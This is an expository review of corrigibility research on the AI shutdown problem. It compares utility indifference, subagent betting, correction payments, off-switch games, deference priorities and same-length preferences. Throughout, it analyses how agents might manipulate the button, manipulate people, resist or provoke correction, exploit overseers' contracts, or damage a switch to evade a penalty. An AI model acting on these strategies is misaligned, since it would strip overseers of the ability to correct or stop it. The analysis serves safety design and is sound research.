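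### Imagining that somebody else has set the button

The lottery trick works because the agent conditions on "no press", and if the device hasn't pressed the button, the ticket must have won. Some designs replace conditioning with an intervention, written do(no press) or do(press), which sets the button's state in the agent's model without changing the causes of a press. Under do(no press), the ticket still has a one in a million chance of winning, so buying it and building the device is worth about 99 units, and the agent does neither.

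Taylor (2016), in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes how to build such an agent with a three-sided die that it can't see. With a tiny probability ε, the die activates a hidden mechanism that stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it activates a mechanism that pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the agent's utility is:

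U = w × u, if the mechanism blocks the button

U = (1 − w) × v, if the mechanism pushes the button

U = 0, otherwise

Its expected utility is then roughly:

ε × (w × E[u | do(no press); a] + (1 − w) × E[v | do(press); a])

This scheme doesn't compensate the agent for being corrected, so nobody has to forecast its loss. The agent cares only about worlds in which a hidden mechanism controls the button and physical force on the button makes no difference, so it has no reason to push the button or guard it. Until the button's state is settled, the agent maximises a weighted average of u and v. It then sees whether the button is down and pursues the matching goal. Taylor expects it to gather resources beforehand and put off important decisions until it knows which goal it will have.

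*Human Control*, by Carey and Everitt, favours this causal indifference over the payment scheme, partly because the agent prepares for shutdown. Causal indifference also avoids the payment scheme's requirement that every instruction have some chance of occurring, which is needed because E[v | press; a] is undefined if action a makes a press impossible. The paper's result for the payment scheme guarantees obedience only to instructions that arise under the agent's own plan, while its result for causal indifference covers an instruction that somebody imposes from outside.

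The agent still accepts bad bets, but of a new kind. In the worlds it cares about, the die determines whether the button goes down, whatever people try to do, so the agent acts as if the button's state were independent of anyone's attempt to press it. Suppose w is one half, and a unit of money is worth the same under u and v. A stranger offers the agent a bet that pays it 11 units if the button's state fails to match what people tried to do and loses it 10 if it matches. The agent acts as if a mismatch had even odds, so it expects to gain half a unit and accepts. In reality the button nearly always works, so the agent nearly always loses 10 units.

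The Northland case turns out no better. With equal weights on the two outcomes, such an agent values a bet on the country the courier visits at 0.5 and a bet on the other country at 0.4. It therefore picks the first bet, even though that bet is really worth 0.1 and the second is worth 0.8.

Taylor's other problem is more dangerous. If people press the button and it doesn't go down, they may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The button almost never fails, but the agent cares about u in the worlds where the die blocks it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent people from resisting, perhaps by psychological manipulation. Telling people not to use bombs if the button fails would remove this reason, but Taylor calls that solution brittle and unrealistic.

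Taylor traces both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the real probability. Choosing w differently doesn't fix this. One natural choice is to set w so that the imagined odds of a press match the real ones. This gives a design that Chris Olah proposed and Taylor helped formalise in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In this design, a plan is acceptable only if no other plan would do better with the odds of a press held fixed at those the original plan produces.

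In one of the post's examples, the agent can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips and so provoke a press, or destroy the button and make 9. If the button isn't pressed, the agent scores one point per paperclip. If it is pressed, the agent scores 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first, and 0 for making paperclips. No single action is stable. If the agent plans to shut down, no press will come, and with the button's state held fixed it would rather make paperclips. If it plans to make paperclips, a press will come, and it would rather shut down.

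The only stable plan is to choose between the two actions with equal probability. The agent then expects 5 points from either action, but it always scores 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and it has made no paperclips, and when it makes paperclips, somebody presses the button.

The design also makes the agent ignore warnings. A comment on the post describes an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip before making either a paperclip or a staple. If the coin landed heads, the button will be pressed. Paperclips earn points if the button is pressed, and staples earn points if it isn't. A sensible agent would make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. This agent always makes whichever item earns more points, because it imagines that somebody else has set the button and so learns nothing about it from the coin. The commenter wanted an agent that notices signs of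 a coming shutdown and starts to wind down safely, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

### Two subagents that bet on the button

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) divides the AI into two subagents. One pursues u and plans as if do(no press) were certain, while the other pursues v and plans as if do(press) were certain. They can negotiate and make binding contracts, but if either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead.

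Each subagent is sure it knows whether the button will be pressed, so they agree to bet all their influence on it. The v subagent takes over if the button is pressed, and the u subagent takes over if it isn't. Each thinks it gains control and gives up nothing. Until one takes over, neither will accept a plan it considers worse than the default, so the AI won't build a successor that can't shut down. Wentworth and Lorell also argue, with less confidence, that the AI won't manipulate the button, since neither subagent thinks it can affect whether the button is pressed.

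One reader suspected that the subagents could still agree on manipulation, and gave an example with three equally likely cases. Somebody presses the button in the first case and nobody does in the second, and each is worth 0 under both goals, u and v. In the third, the AI controls the button, and the outcome is worth 6 under u and −6 under v. If the subagents used ordinary conditioning, both would want the AI to leave the button unpressed in the third case, because that would raise expected u given no press from 0 to 3 and expected v given a press from −3 to 0. With interventions, the u subagent expects 2 and the v subagent expects −2, whatever the AI does with the button. The reader accepted that the objection depended on conditioning.

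The proposal leaves much to the designers. If the default action is to do nothing, a subagent that wants shutdown might veto everything else, so v must rate some other action above doing nothing. Another reader described an investment that loses 1 unit now and earns 10 in every later step. A subagent certain of an early shutdown would count only the loss and veto it. The reply was that v doesn't have to value the investment as u does. The AI also has no motive to keep the button working or its operators alive, so it could kill them as a side effect of something else. And the subagents need a shared definition of a press, or they won't agree on who has won the bet.

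Taylor objected that outsiders could win money from this AI too, because it would bet heavily that the button's state is independent of whether a human presses it. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this needn't rule out the design, since a corrigible agent will probably be inefficient in some ways. But they would rather avoid this inefficiency, and they knew of no argument that it is necessary.

They suggested fixing this by adding a third subagent that doesn't care what the AI does. It uses the real world model and tries only to make money on the AI's internal betting markets, which should move the AI's probabilities back towards reality. They had no argument either way on whether the subagent would also give the AI a reason to influence the button.

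If the third subagent succeeded completely, the AI would make sane bets about the button in every situation. The Northland proof shows that such an AI must violate weak indifference or have circular preferences, so if its preferences were consistent, it would sometimes give something up to change the odds of a press. A partial repair might still be worthwhile, because it could correct the AI's largest betting mistakes and leave only a weak motive to touch the button. Nobody has worked out how strong that motive would be for a given improvement in the AI's bets.

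### When control goes to the better forecaster

The subagents' bet is an extreme case of a general result about a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs. Critch (2017) proved the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for Pareto optimal policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

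Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example of two people whose robot will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 units and the whole cake at 30. One is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the arrangement that depends on the colour, even though neither cares about the colour itself. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't offer them this arrangement.

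According to the theorem, an efficient policy starts with a weight for each party. It evaluates each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each weight by the probability that the party had given to whatever the machine has observed. Suppose the weights start out equal, and the parties give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the event happens, the new weights are:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 and 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.38

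If the event doesn't happen, the weights are 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 and 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. Each party expects its own weight to rise to about 0.55 on average, so both would sign. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change. One of Wentworth and Lorell's subagents gives a button press a probability of 0 and the other gives it a probability of 1, so a single observation moves all the weight to one of them.

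Now suppose the parties are the agent and the overseer, and the agent is the better forecaster. The agent gives each of a series of independent events a probability of 0.8, the overseer gives each 0.5, and the events happen four times in five. If eight of the first ten events happen, the agent's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.87. If sixteen of the first twenty happen, it reaches 0.98. An overseer that trusted its own model would have agreed to this arrangement at the start, and would by then have lost nearly all its influence over the machine's decisions.

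This is a poor bargain for an overseer that wants to be able to correct the agent. Good forecasts are no evidence that the agent has the right goal, and the overseer most needs a working button when the agent forecasts well but has the wrong goal. The overseer should therefore turn down some bets that look good to both sides and accept an arrangement that is inefficient in Critch's sense. The theorem also assumes that the parties still disagree despite having common knowledge of each other's beliefs. An overseer that learned from the agent's forecasts before signing would have less to lose. Critch and Russell add that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They leave for later work the case in which the parties keep some active control over the machine, as an overseer with a button does.

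An indifferent agent, however, makes bad bets about its own correction because it gives no weight to the possibility that its correction button will be pressed. In return for almost nothing, it would agree to hand over everything it controls if the button is pressed. An overseer could take that bet itself to keep the assets out of other hands, but it would have to reach the agent first, since any outsider can offer the same terms.

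## Payments that do not rely on shared beliefs

An overseer that can't read the agent's forecasts, and has reason to doubt its answers, might look for a payment that keeps the agent indifferent whatever it believes. Economists study such rules in mechanism design, the theory of auctions, contracts and other arrangements for people with private information. The standard theory assumes that everyone, including the designer, shares a prior. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, trace their approach to the economist Robert Wilson, who wanted trading rules to be "belief-free", so that they wouldn't depend on what the traders think is probable.

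A second-price auction comes close to this ideal. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her does best by bidding that amount, whatever she expects her rivals to bid. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, she has to guess how much the others will bid.

A rule works ex post if nobody would want to change their choice after learning the true state of the world. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) prove that this is equivalent to working for every set of beliefs if, for example, the designer can make payments of any size that simply add to the participants' payoffs. The equivalence can fail if the payments have to sum to zero. A correction payment is only a term in the agent's utility, so nobody else has to make a payment to balance it. The equivalence therefore seems to apply, which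 would mean that a payment that works for every belief has to be right in every state.

### What the evidence has to settle

A state here includes both what the agent would achieve if nobody pressed the button and what it would achieve if somebody did. Let L be the difference, which is the true loss from correction, and let T be a payment that the overseer calculates after the press from whatever evidence it has by then. The agent's expected total is:

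E[U; a] = E[u without a press; a] + q × E[T − L | press; a]

An agent that is certain of the state is indifferent only if the payment T equals the loss L in that state. If two states would leave the overseer with the same evidence but have different losses, the payment is the same in both and so is wrong in at least one. An agent certain of that state has a motive to seek or resist a press. If the evidence always determines the loss, the overseer can pay that amount, and the last term is then zero whatever the agent believes.

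Offering the agent a choice of payment rules doesn't relax this condition. Suppose two agents are each certain of a different state, but both states produce the same evidence. The agents would expect the same payment from every rule, so they would receive the same amount even though their losses differ. The button lottery described earlier avoids this problem only because it sometimes lets the agent carry on, which tests the agent's forecast.

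Exact settlement would also solve some of the earlier problems. The agent couldn't gain by choosing when to be corrected, because the payment would never be too large. It also wouldn't buy the lottery ticket and build the device that presses the button, because the payment after a press would reflect a losing ticket. But the agent would still accept the sealed bet on its own shutdown, because its total depends only on what it would achieve without a press.

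### Settlement after the fact

In London, an actuary could come close to exact settlement. Other people travel to Tower Bridge and St Paul's whether or not Bob does, so the evening's traffic records cover both journeys. The actuary pays Bob £25 if a road near St Paul's was closed, and £2 if a short cut was open. Bob can no longer profit from knowing about the short cut before the device does, because the actuary will know about it when calculating the payment.

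But the actuary must not use Bob's own arrival time. If Bob would have earned £100 at the bridge, and the actuary tops up whatever he earns at St Paul's to £100, Bob can stop for dinner on the way and lose nothing. To keep the payment constant after a press, the actuary has to work out how long the journey should have taken. Bob also mustn't be able to alter the records, for example by reporting an imaginary accident near St Paul's.

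Traffic continues without Bob, but an agent's project stops when the agent does, so the overseer never sees the u that the agent would have produced. Two states that differ only in whether the project would have succeeded leave the same evidence, so no payment can suit both an agent certain of success and an agent certain of failure. Better investigators could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. A second copy of the agent, left running on the same project, would provide some evidence, but an overseer worried enough to stop one copy will rarely want to leave another running.

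### Bounding the loss

Evidence that doesn't determine the exact loss may still limit it to a range. Suppose the loss must lie between l and h, a range of width w, and the overseer pays the midpoint. The gap is then between −w/2 and w/2, whatever the agent believes about the loss within that range. By the earlier rule, the agent gains at most d × w/2 by shifting the chance of a press by d. If every way of shifting that chance loses the agent more than w/2 units of u per unit of probability, the agent leaves the button alone. The midpoint keeps the largest possible gap as small as it can be, because any other payment is further from one end of the range.

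The agent could also move presses from one situation to another without changing the overall chance of a press. The bound still holds if d counts every case in which the agent changes whether a press happens.

In the first example of deception, the agent gave up 5 units per unit of probability by manipulating, so the midpoint is safe if the range is less than 10 units wide. For a persuasive agent that gives up only 0.02 units, the range has to be narrower than 0.1.

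Suppose the evidence in London shows only that Bob's loss is between £2, with the short cut, and £25, with the closed road. A payment at the midpoint, £13.50, differs from his actual loss by at most £11.50. The table compares this payment with others.

| Payment | Gap with the short cut (loss £2) | Gap on an ordinary evening (loss £10) | Gap with the closed road (loss £25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's estimate, £10 | +£8 | £0 | −£15 |
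| Bottom of the range, £2 | £0 | −£8 | −£23 |
| Midpoint, £13.50 | +£11.50 | +£3.50 | −£11.50 |
| Top of the range, £25 | +£23 | +£15 | £0 |

Paying the midpoint gives Bob a small motive to seek a press on an ordinary evening, whereas paying the device's estimate would give him none. The range also has to include unlikely cases. If the route to the bridge might be blocked, Bob's loss could be −£20. Including that case moves the midpoint to £2.50 and almost doubles the worst gap, to £22.50.

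A range limits what the agent can gain by searching for actions the overseer misjudges. If the range covers every action open to the agent, the gap never exceeds w/2, however many actions the agent considers.

Paying the top of the range removes any motive to resist, because the agent never expects to lose more than it receives. But it also rewards the agent for provoking corrections. With a payment of £25, Bob gains £15 from a button press on an ordinary evening, so he goes looking for Alice instead of walking to the bridge. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a shutdown reward of 100 had the same effect on a sound agent. An overseer that fears resistance far more than lost work might accept this, but it should then give the agent a harmless way to press the button.

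The best payment may not be the midpoint if the agent must give up different amounts to prevent a press and to provoke one. Suppose it gives up at least r units per unit of probability to prevent a press and at least k to provoke one. A payment is safe if it is more than h − r and less than l + k, and such a payment exists whenever r + k is more than w. If preventing a press costs Bob at least £20 and provoking one at least £5, any payment between £5 and £7 is safe. The midpoint is unsafe because, with the short cut, he would gain £11.50 by provoking a press, which might cost him only £5.

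Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over bets*, find that what people would lose by manipulating an event also limits how much they can bet on it. In one example, two team members disagree about a project's prospects and bet on whether they will complete it. Either can wreck the project by shirking. If the bet pays one of them more for failure than she would lose by shirking, she always shirks, and the bet no longer reflects their disagreement. Two people who want to bet can keep the stakes below this level. An overseer has less freedom because its ignorance of the loss determines the stakes, so it can only gather more evidence or make the agent lose more by manipulating.

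The payment still relies on one shared belief, that the loss lies within the range. An agent with a sign error in its reward function may expect a loss that the overseer has ruled out, and the bound then fails. Designers can guarantee a range by capping the scores. If u always lies between 0 and 100 and shutting down is always worth 5, the loss must be between −5 and 95, even for an agent with very strange beliefs about the world. The loss can then differ from the midpoint, 45, by up to 50, so the guarantee holds only if manipulation reduces the agent's score by at least 50 per unit of probability, which is half the maximum score. Rescaling u doesn't help, because this reduction changes in the same proportion.

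### Contracts that exploit a mistaken forecast

A party that knows the other side is mistaken may design a contract to profit from the mistake. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, give the example of a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 to do so. After one game, she would pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino lets her choose between paying $6 per game and getting the first game free with the option to buy ten more for $49.99. A visitor who foresees her change of taste chooses to pay $6 per game, because at that price she will stop after one. A visitor who doesn't foresee it takes the free game, expecting to leave afterwards, but then buys the other ten for $49.99.

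Both the casino and the naive visitor think they are getting the better of the deal. In the model, the firm earns more from customers who are more wrong about their future tastes. If the firm and its customers had the same prior, it would offer everyone a single contract and exploit nobody. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that the firm would offer the same contracts whichever side's forecast was correct, though the answer determines who ends up worse off.

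People make mistakes of this kind. Eliaz and Spiegler cite the economist Lawrence Ausubel's comparison of two credit card offers, one charging 4.9 percent for six months and the other 6.9 percent for nine. Both charged the same rate afterwards. More people accepted the first offer, but most of them would have been better off with the second.

An overseer writes the terms of a correction payment but may well have a worse forecast than the agent, which leaves the overseer open to exploitation. Suppose an agent would lose 20 units from correction at any time. It offers to accept no payment for a correction in its first month in return for 50 units for any later one. An overseer that expects to find faults early might think this a good deal. But if it accepts, the agent will resist correction in the first month, when it would lose 20 units, and seek it afterwards, when it would gain a net 30.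 The agent therefore has a strong interest in when its faults come to light.

Disagreements can also lead to very large bets. If the casino and its customer could both verify her future tastes, they would want to bet unlimited sums on them, but they can verify only how much she gambles, which caps the stakes. The more events a negotiated correction payment depends on, the more an agent can bet on. An overseer that sets the midpoint itself and refuses to negotiate keeps the stakes within w/2. As with Critch's theorem on control passing to the better forecaster, the overseer should decline some deals that look good by its own model.

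### Repeated dealings without a common prior

A poor forecaster can improve if it faces the same kind of decision many times. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, study repeated interaction between a principal, who sets the terms, and an agent, who responds to them. Both learn the true state after each round. In their main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, a regulator decides whether to approve it, and both eventually find out whether the drug was good. The states can follow any sequence, so neither party needs a prior over it.

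The principal has to know something about how the agent behaves. Camara and colleagues assume that the agent has little regret, which means that in hindsight it couldn't have done much better by consistently replacing one response with another. A well-informed agent could do well enough to meet this standard while ignoring what it knows whenever that hurts the principal. The paper therefore also requires the agent to make full use of any private information, whatever terms the principal sets.

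The principal forecasts each state from the record so far and keeps the forecasts calibrated, so that events it gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. It then treats its forecast as a common prior and picks the terms that work best even if the agent's response is only nearly optimal. Camara and colleagues prove that if the agent's regret vanishes over time and the agent knows no more than the principal, the principal's average payoff approaches what the best fixed terms would have earned in hindsight. One part of the shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the agent may know more than the principal, a further shortfall can remain however many rounds they play.

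*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) makes the method practical when there are many possible states. It shows that the forecasts only need to be unbiased across the rounds in which they lead the principal to choose particular terms and expect a particular response, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. The regret bound then grows linearly with the number of states instead of exponentially.

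Collina and colleagues also address near ties, where the agent hardly cares which of two actions it takes but the principal cares a lot. The earlier method avoided these ties by assuming that the two parties' interests were closely aligned. For some kinds of contract, Collina and colleagues instead find terms that create no such ties. An indifference scheme can't use this solution because it is designed to make the agent indifferent to a press that matters greatly to the overseer.

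These methods might suit Bob if he crossed London every evening, since the device could check the traffic on both routes each time and correct its estimates, but they don't cover a single, final shutdown. The proofs require the state to be revealed after every round, and once the button is pressed, the overseer can't observe what the agent would have done otherwise. A final shutdown also leaves no later rounds in which to use what the overseer has learned. Moreover, a single mistake that adds 1,000 units of regret raises the average over 10,000 rounds by only 0.1, so an agent can have low average regret while misbehaving in the round that matters most. The mechanisms of Camara and colleagues also set terms according to past states and ignore the agent's past responses, so an overseer using them would have to disregard earlier attempts to tamper with the button.

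### Letting an uncertain agent defer

Designs without a correction payment don't need a forecast of the loss from correction, but they rely on other beliefs. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, an agent wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know what the person prefers. It can act, shut itself down, or propose the action and let the person decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice.

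Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If he asks, he expects her to agree nine times in ten, and the booking is worth 45 on average when she does, so asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if Alice approves exactly the actions that are good for her, asking is never worse than acting without asking. It is strictly better if Rob thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

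Neth's main criticism is that Alice's answer may be misleading. Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

When e exceeds about 1.2 percent, this falls below 40 and Rob books without asking. The more confident Rob is, the fewer mistakes he will tolerate. If he thinks the booking is worth between −1 and 99, he asks only if Alice's answers are wrong less than about once in 10,000. An off switch should guard against overconfidence about the person's wishes, among other faults, but in this design that overconfidence also makes the agent less willing to defer.

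Neth also questions whether Rob would want to know Alice's answer. The proof closely resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should doubt this somewhat and can sometimes rationally refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes rationally refuse it too.

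Leaving the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't avoid these problems, because the overseer still has to choose the agent's prior over human preferences. Neth points out that this is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function. The analysis is harder with two agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) calculate when two robots will both accept human supervision, which depends on what the robots believe about the person's rationality and the game they are playing. In some cases, a robot becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational.

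### Ranking deference above the task

A bonus for asking would restore deference. If Alice's answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, asking leaves Rob 0.32 units worse off than booking at once, so any bonus larger than that is enough. But the bonus needed depends on Rob's beliefs, which the overseer may not know. A bonus greater than anything Rob could gain by acting alone would work whatever he believes.

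This is roughly how Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ensures deference. The 2026 paper gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on these objectives, with weights large enough that lower objectives can't outweigh deference. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, and the weights on the first four objectives are 73, 43, 42 and 41. For deference, waiting scores +1 and acting alone scores −1, a difference of 146 after weighting. Honesty, low impact and the task can together make a difference of at most 145, so the agent waits. Shutting itself down also scores −1, so the agent has no motive to seek shutdown.

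Deference here doesn't depend on a forecast, because the first objective scores the kind of action the agent takes, not its consequences. Nayebi also proves a limit on the chance of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly. With the weights above, if the least harmful irreversible action scores −0.5 for side effects, the chance of failure in a single decision is at most about three times the combined error from learning and planning.

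The second and fourth objectives do depend on forecasts, because they compare what the agent expects after its action with what it would expect after doing nothing. If the agent wrongly believes that an action won't affect the switch, it expects no penalty for that action, even if the action breaks the switch. The baseline also depends on beliefs, and Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate it. But this could bring back a disagreement between two world models. Suppose the monitors estimate a 90 percent chance that the switch will work if the agent does nothing, while the agent estimates 99 percent. The penalty is the difference between the two estimates, so the agent could reduce it to zero by damaging the switch until its own estimate fell to 90 percent.

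Deference also makes the person's beliefs more important. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The proof that the design benefits people assumes they are vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. Asking before every action also limits the agent's autonomy.

### Comparing only outcomes of the same length

Thornley's same-length proposal prevents the agent from weighing shutdown against carrying on. The agent prefers one outcome to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. It prefers 100 paperclips to 90 if it runs for a year in either case, but has no preference between making 100 in a year and making 5 before a shutdown tomorrow.

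As Thornley explains, an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either of them if it improves even slightly. An agent with a preferential gap also has no preference between the options, but a small improvement to one need not create a preference. A correction payment has to balance two values exactly, whereas a preferential gap requires no such balance, so neither the overseer nor the agent has to estimate the loss from correction.

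The agent still needs a way to choose when it doesn't know how long it will run. One rule gives each length a fixed weight that doesn't depend on how likely it is. Suppose an early shutdown and a full run each have a weight of one half, and the agent expects 5 units from the first and 100 from the second. Leaving the button alone is worth 52.5. Giving up 2 units in either case to make a press less likely lowers this to 50.5, however much the probability changes, so the agent doesn't do it.

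These totals rely on the agent's own forecasts of what it would achieve at each length. Thornley's framework likewise uses the agent's beliefs throughout, not objective probabilities. An agent that misjudges how well its plans will work will choose bad ones, but the mistake won't give it a motive to control the button.

Fixed weights, like other ways of ignoring the real odds of shutdown, can lead the agent to accept bad bets. Suppose the true chance of an early shutdown is 10 percent, and a bet pays the agent 3 units if it is shut down early and costs it 2 otherwise. The agent values the bet at half a unit and accepts it, but loses 1.5 on average. The lottery trick can also return if the agent estimates the value of each run length from the cases in which it runs for that long. With the ticket and the device, a full run happens only if the ticket wins, so the agent expects 299 units from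 a full run and 4 from an early shutdown. Weighted equally, these give 151.5, so the agent builds the device and almost certainly shuts itself down. Replacing conditioning with an intervention, as in causal indifference, would prevent this trick, but the agent would still accept the bad bet.
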